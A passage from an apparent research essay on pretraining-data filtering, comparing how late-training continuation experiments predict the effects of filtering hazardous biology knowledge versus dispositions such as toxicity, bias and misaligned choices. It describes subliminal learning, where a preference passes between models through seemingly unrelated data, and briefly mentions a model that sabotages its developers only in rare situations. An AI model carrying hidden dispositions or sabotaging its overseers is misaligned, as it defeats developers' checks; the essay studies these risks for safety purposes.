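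A model that continues training on clean text has already learned to recognise abuse, as had Li and colleagues' models trained partly on 4chan. If it keeps that ability, later safety training may work better on it than on a model that was never trained on abusive text. So the incomplete forgetting that lets toxicity return could also help the model avoid it. Comparing the two kinds of model before and after identical preference training would test this.

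### When default behavior is what matters

A change in default behavior matters even if someone could reverse it, because most people who use a chat model are not trying to make it abusive. If a service produces a million replies a day and the toxic share falls from 1% to 0.4%, users receive 6,000 fewer toxic replies each day, regardless of what the model could produce when deliberately provoked.

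Dangerous technical knowledge is different because a single success may be enough. If someone makes 100 independent attempts to get a dangerous answer, each with a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87%. Halving the success rate per attempt to 1% lowers this only to 63%. It therefore makes practical sense to score toxicity by its average rate and dangerous knowledge by the best answer someone can obtain. But these scores measure different things, so comparing them is weak evidence of whether training changes toxicity or knowledge more readily.

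Rathi and Radford point out that, for some technical information with both good and bad uses, what matters is the ability a model makes available to its users, not everything it has learned. They still consider filtering the safer option because safeguards added after pretraining are weak. A developer who releases the parameters also can't rely on default behavior, since anyone can retrain the model. Some dispositions call for a worst-case test, because a model that sabotages its developers only in one rare situation could still look excellent on average.

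Some changes in disposition do last through ordinary further training. Maini and colleagues measured the compliance rates in their table after the mathematics training, so the fall from 38.8% to 20.0% survived it. They also found that compliance after the mathematics training was about 8% when they added a warning marker during pretraining, compared with about 30% when they added it only in fine-tuning. The effects of Tice and colleagues' alignment stories also partly survived later training.

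In all these cases, however, the researchers had added text that showed or explained better conduct, or that labelled bad conduct as bad. The results are evidence that a disposition can last when pretraining teaches it, but much weaker evidence that one will last when a filter has only removed examples of its opposite.

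## What can a continuation experiment show about each kind of filtering?

A developer deciding whether to filter a pretraining corpus wants to know how a model trained on the filtered text from the start would turn out. A continuation experiment measures only how much difference the filter makes when applied late in training. How well that result predicts the effect of filtering from the start depends on what the filter targets.

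### Two effects and what they cost

To measure the late effect, a researcher copies one checkpoint and continues training one copy on unfiltered text and the other on filtered text, with everything else the same. Let C_u and C_f be the two copies' scores on some test. Let P_u and P_f be the scores of two models trained from random parameters, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. Then

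late effect = C_u − C_f

full effect = P_u − P_f

and g, the share of the gap that continuation closes, is the first divided by the second.

The late effect has two parts. If K is the checkpoint's score before the extra training, then

C_u − C_f = (C_u − K) + (K − C_f).

The late effect is the sum of what the unfiltered copy gained and what the filtered copy lost, both measured from the checkpoint's score. A late effect of six points could mean that the unfiltered copy gained six points in virology and the filtered copy forgot nothing. Only the loss is evidence of removal, so the checkpoint's score is needed as much as the two copies' scores. Practice at the test raises both copies' scores, which increases the measured gain and reduces the measured loss.

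Measuring the late effect takes very little compute. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a complete run of 550 billion tokens took about 15,632 processor-hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At that speed, 1 billion tokens take about 28 processor-hours, or 13 minutes on their cluster of 128. A less efficient group that needed 20,000 processor-hours for the full run would need about 36 for 1 billion tokens.

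The short training run that saves compute is also the experiment's main weakness. At the batch size used in pretraining, 1 billion tokens amount to about 240 updates, after more than 119,000 in pretraining. The two copies therefore share more than 99% of their training.

### Sign, ranking and size

The effect of filtering late in training can predict the sign of the effect of filtering from the start if the removed text shifts the trait in the same direction whenever the model trains on it. That assumption is fairly safe for knowledge, since withholding virology papers should not teach a model virology. It is less safe for dispositions, because filtering from the start seemed to backfire in Maini and colleagues' experiment, but the same filter could make a model safer if applied after the model has learned what harmful content looks like.

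Predicting which of two filters works better is harder, because g can differ between them. Suppose filter A has a full effect of 12 points and filter B has one of 6, but g is 0.05 for A and 0.2 for B. The late effects would be 0.6 and 1.2 points, so B would look twice as effective as A, though its full effect is half as large. The ranking is most reliable when the filters differ only in strictness, such as a strict and a lenient filter for the same biology. It is least reliable for comparing a value filter with a knowledge filter, because the claim being examined is that g differs between those two.

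To predict the size of the full effect, a researcher needs an estimate of g from at least one pair of models trained from the start. The prediction is the late effect divided by g, so a small g magnifies the noise. If g is 0.5 and the late effect is 6 points, give or take 1, the predicted full effect is 12, give or take 2. If g is 0.05 and the late effect is 0.6, give or take 1, the prediction is 12, give or take 20.

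The same text can also have different effects depending on whether a model trains on it early or late. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 200 billion tokens. Some models trained only on general text, while others had up to 5% of either music notation, chemistry or mathematical proofs mixed in. Each model then trained on the specialised text alone until it stopped improving. The models with early exposure finished with a lower loss on unseen specialised text, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. Replaying general text during the final stage helped the models without early exposure but did not close the gap.

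Those differences in loss are small, but the early-exposure music model matched the other model's best result after 1.75 times less pretraining. But when the researchers had only 30 million tokens of music, adding it during the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining worked better than adding it from the start, because the early-exposure models were trained on the same few documents repeatedly until they overfitted. So for a narrow subject with little text, it is hard to guess even whether earlier or later exposure will work better.

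In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) used short runs to plan a longer one. They wanted to put ten unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run, so they first checked whether the experiments would interfere with one another. For each experiment, they took a checkpoint, trained it for a few steps with about 1% of the text replaced by that experiment's data, and measured all ten outcomes. The check detected a known case, in which training on the answers to one science exam raised the score on a harder version of it by 6.2 points. It found no interference among the ten experiments.

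They judged the check suitable for every experiment except one, which concerned passages that the model could complete word for word although its training data never contained them in that form. The likely reason is that a short run can show the effect of adding text but not of leaving it out, since a model that has already learned a text changes little after a few steps without it.

Their main method can also save money by combining several experiments in one training run. The combined run altered only 1.8% of its 210 billion tokens, and accuracy on 10,000 unrelated questions hardly changed (55.2%, compared with 55.5% for the ordinary model). A group could withhold several small, unrelated sets of facts in the same run and measure the full effect of each. The method suits broad filters less well because, as Bordt and Pawelczyk warn, changing a large part of the data could alter the model's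 overall behavior.

### A null result for knowledge and a large one for values

If a short filtered continuation leaves a biology score unchanged, the knowledge lasts through that much training, but this is almost no evidence about whether the filter would keep a new model from acquiring it. For example, much hazardous biology knowledge seems to have survived a short run on Wikipedia, yet filtering from the start kept it out.

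A clear effect of late filtering on knowledge is more useful. Filtering from the start withholds everything that late filtering does and much more, so its effect should usually be at least as large. This is consistent with Rathi and Radford's results in small models, where starting the filter late made it much weaker.

A continuation experiment may make filtering's effect on dispositions look larger or more permanent than it would be if the whole pretraining run were filtered, because recent text influences a model more than older text. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw this recency bias when they added faint random noise to some training documents and later tried to detect which ones had carried it. Detection worked better for documents from late in the run.

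Tice and colleagues added alignment documents to a model's training data. Chat training removed more than half of the advantage from documents added in a short continuation, but less than half when the documents were added throughout pretraining. Filtering removes text instead of adding it, so its effects might fade differently, but there is no obvious reason why a disposition changed by omission should last longer.

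A researcher can reduce this problem by giving both copies the same chat training before scoring them. The scores then describe the model people would use, but they still don't measure how well the disposition would withstand training against it.

### Rewriting a stretch of OLMo's training

In *Rewriting History* (2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues ran the most careful continuation experiments on both facts and bias. They took early checkpoints of OLMo 2, altered the text that came next, and repeated that stretch of training with the same document order, learning rate and internal state of the training program as in the original run. They used models of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, usually training the smaller for 500 steps and the larger for 150.

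For the main experiment on facts, they used 12 kinds of simple statements, such as what a country's capital is or who makes a product. They chose facts that the model got wrong at every checkpoint before the end of the stretch, then consistently got right until much later. In the milder version, they replaced every document that mentioned both halves of a chosen fact, such as France and Paris. This changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. In the harsher version, they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which changed 17% to 44%.

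Accuracy on the chosen facts fell in both versions. After the milder version, it was still 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer of each kind. The harsher version stopped the models from learning the facts at all. Scores on other facts barely changed, so the damage was specific to the chosen facts.

They then tried harder questions from three exams. These questions often don't contain two names to search for, so they used a keyword search to find the documents that best matched each question and its answer, and replaced about 1,000 documents per question. The table shows accuracy on the chosen questions, averaged over three runs. Always giving the most common answer would score 25% to 28%.

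| Model | Exam | Documents replaced | Original text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | MMLU | 10.2% | 89.8% | 76.0% |
| 1 billion | OpenBookQA | 3.8% | 88.7% | 70.2% |
| 1 billion | SciQ | 15.4% | 89.8% | 48.3% |
| 7 billion | MMLU | 10.0% | 84.8% | 46.8% |
| 7 billion | OpenBookQA | 6.6% | 78.0% | 65.3% |
| 7 billion | SciQ | 21.3% | 80.6% | 50.6% |

The matching was crude. GPT-5 checked a sample from all the fact and exam experiments and found that between 10% and 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the test and the search method. A filter with that accuracy would leave some relevant text in place, which may be why the models still learned many of the answers. Moving matching documents into an earlier stretch had the opposite effect, raising the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 12% to 59% on SciQ questions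 it would normally learn later.

To study bias, Nadkarni and colleagues used WinoBias sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different jobs. They picked sentence pairs that the model got right when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and wrong when it didn't. They then changed the stereotyped pronouns to the opposite gender in every document that mentioned one of the relevant jobs. The gap between stereotyped and unstereotyped sentences narrowed in both models, for jobs associated with men and for jobs associated with women. The smaller model started with more bias and changed more.

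The pronoun swap altered only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. Replacing documents that named both halves of a fact altered 1% to 8.5%, and the harsher version altered 28% to 53%. Like many others, this comparison sets a contradicted disposition against withheld facts, because the swap replaced stereotyped examples with contradicting ones, while the fact filters replaced documents with unrelated ones. The figures therefore don't show that bias takes far less text to change than knowledge. The bias tests were also small, with 18 to 91 sentence pairs.

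The experiments on facts measure prevention, not removal. The model got all the chosen facts wrong at the start, so K was zero and there was no knowledge to remove. On MMLU, for example, the larger model's late effect of 38 points comes entirely from one copy learning more than the other. In the bias experiment, the researchers chose the pairs by the model's answers at the end of the stretch, so the model may not have had some of the stereotypes at the beginning either.

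To test removal, the researcher would change only how the questions are chosen. They would pick facts that the model already gets right at the start and that the original run keeps getting right, then withhold them in the same way. The effect would probably be much smaller, since older facts seem to fade slowly. Both sets of facts could come from the same checkpoint, and the difference between their effects late in the run would separate failing to learn from forgetting.

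### Controls

A continuation experiment needs to compare the model trained on filtered text with a copy that continues on unfiltered text. Nadkarni and colleagues' results show why comparing it with the original model isn't enough. The original run answered every chosen question correctly by the end of the stretch of training. When they repeated that training on the same text, the models scored only 78% to 90%, because small differences in how the processors share the work change the outcome. Anyone who compared the altered run with the original would have mistaken up to 22 points of chance variation for an effect of the data.

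This variation also makes several runs necessary. Scores from repeated runs on the original text had a standard deviation of roughly 1 to 5 points. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the difference between one filtered run and one unfiltered run has a standard error of 3 × √2, or 4.2 points. With five runs of each, the standard error falls to 1.9 points. Ten runs of 1 billion tokens would take less than 300 hours of processor time, under 2% of what one full model requires, so there is little reason to skip them. Some of the exams had fewer than 100 chosen questions, so a test with more questions would also give steadier scores.

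Removing documents also changes what else the model trains on, because other text takes their place. Nadkarni and colleagues matched each replacement to the length of the original, and over 96% had exactly the same number of tokens. In one version of their annealing filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with ones that their word list had flagged but their classifier had passed, which kept the amount of science roughly constant. Without that step, a lower biology score might only mean that the model had trained on less science. A run with the same amount of text removed at random, like the one in the Persian study, guards against a similar mistake.

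A researcher should also check whether the replacement text contradicts the removed text, as cheerful stories about AI would if they replaced hostile ones. Any replay needs filtering too, because if half of the continuation is unfiltered replay, the "filtered" copy still trains on about half as much unwanted material as the unfiltered copy.

A null result needs a positive control, meaning a trait that the run should be able to change. One option is to train the checkpoint on some invented facts shortly before copying it. If those facts don't fade during the filtered run, the run was too short or too weak to test whether filtering removes older knowledge. An invented disposition, taught with the same number of documents, would serve as the control for values.

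Dispositions and knowledge also need to be tested in the same way, with the same number of examples in the prompt and the same amount of removed material in any retraining.

### Dispositions in text that looks harmless

A value filter can remove only what it recognises. If documents it misses also carry the disposition, the experiment will underestimate how much the training data matters.

An extreme case is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preference from seemingly unrelated data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied this in small base models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained a "teacher" to favour a particular animal, had it write sequences of numbers, filtered these, and trained a "student" on what was left. They compared each student with a control student trained on numbers from the unmodified model. In the table, a run counts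 as a success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every control.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median increase in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

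Earlier work had suggested that the teacher and student must start from the same random parameters. Tang and colleagues found transfer without that, but it was usually weak. They also traced part of the signal to the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. When they replaced the numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies, the Pythia students still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference, while the OLMo students acquired only 5% to 36%.

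In another version, the student wrote ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. The preference still transferred after the researchers screened the text for the animal and related words. When they restricted training to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and excluded animal names, the transfer dropped sharply but did not disappear between models with the same origin.

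These results come from models with at most about 1 billion parameters and from preferences about things like animals, so they don't show that hostility towards people would spread in the same way. For ordinary web text, written by people and by many different models, the effect is probably small. The risk is greater when a developer trains a model on text generated by its own earlier versions, as in some of the detoxification experiments. The developer can't tell from a toxicity score whether such text also carries other preferences.

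A 2026 forum report describes a more ordinary way for a filter to fail. The researchers briefly trained a midtrained OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 chat examples. They ranked the examples in several ways by how much each seemed to contribute to a habit, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Then they removed the top 10% or 25% and trained again. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random. Refusing harmful requests seemed to be the exception.

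Training only on coding examples also produced many of the habits. The researchers suggest that the model had already learned them in midtraining, where much of the text resembles chat data, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out. This fits the mixture account. The researchers' methods did work when the source was narrow. After training on a mix that was half risky financial advice, the model gave misaligned answers 19% of the time. Removing the examples that a language model had flagged cut this to zero, while removing a random half of the data cut it only to 14%.

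The report concerns chat training with a small set of added parameters, and a reader who quickly tried to repeat the part on bold text got a different result. Even so, the report suggests that any null result for a value filter would be ambiguous. The disposition might be hard to change, the filter might have missed the text that carries it, or the remaining text might be bringing out something the model learned long before. Researchers can determine whether the filter is at fault by planting a disposition with known documents. If removing exactly those documents works and the filter does not, the filter missed them.

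### A crossed experiment

The most informative design would test all four combinations of filtered or unfiltered pretraining with filtered or unfiltered annealing. A researcher would do this once for a value filter and once for a knowledge filter, using the same model size and annealing mix both times.

Most of the expensive work is already done, because O'Brien and colleagues released pre-annealing versions of both their unfiltered and strictly filtered models. Tice and colleagues use the unfiltered one as their baseline. The table gives the existing results for biology on the fill-in test and for misaligned choices on the article questions. The figures for misaligned choices come from models trained on a different midtraining mix, so they are only a rough guide to what to expect.

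| Pretraining | Annealing | Hazardous biology | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Unfiltered | 36.3% | 44.7% |
| Unfiltered | Filtered | To run | To run |
| Filtered | Unfiltered | To run | To run |
| Filtered | Filtered | 24.4% | 30.9% |

If every run uses O'Brien and colleagues' annealing mix, the first and last biology results can stay, and the value test needs no new model for the first row of the table. That leaves five annealing runs, plus a sixth with text removed at random. Each uses 50 billion tokens, so the six would take about 8,500 hours of processor time, a little over half of what one full model takes. Running every condition three times would take about as much processor time as two full models. The design still needs Tice and colleagues' filtered model as it was before midtraining.

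The second row shows the late effect. If dispositions change more readily than knowledge, the misaligned share should fall most of the way from 45% to 31% while the biology score stays near 36%. If change depends on whether the later text contradicts a trait, the misaligned share should stay near 45%, because removing discussion of AI only withholds examples. Then the two values of g would be similar, and the usual claim would be false for this pair of filters.

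The third row shows how easily a model acquires a trait when the unwanted text comes late in training. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about propensities and knowledge, the disposition should appear quickly and the biology slowly. The final scores may not show this difference, because there may be enough unwanted text to teach both. Even their lightest filter flagged 2% of the annealing documents, which would be about 1 billion tokens if those documents are of average length. That is more than three times as much text as they used to teach hazardous biology back to the filtered models. The researcher should therefore save checkpoints during training and compare how fast the two traits appear, which adds almost nothing to the cost.

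With single runs, the number of test questions alone would give g a standard error of about 0.17 for the biology and 0.10 for the misaligned choices, before counting variation between runs. Errors of that size would be small enough to distinguish a g of 0.8 from 0.2, but not 0.3 from 0.2.
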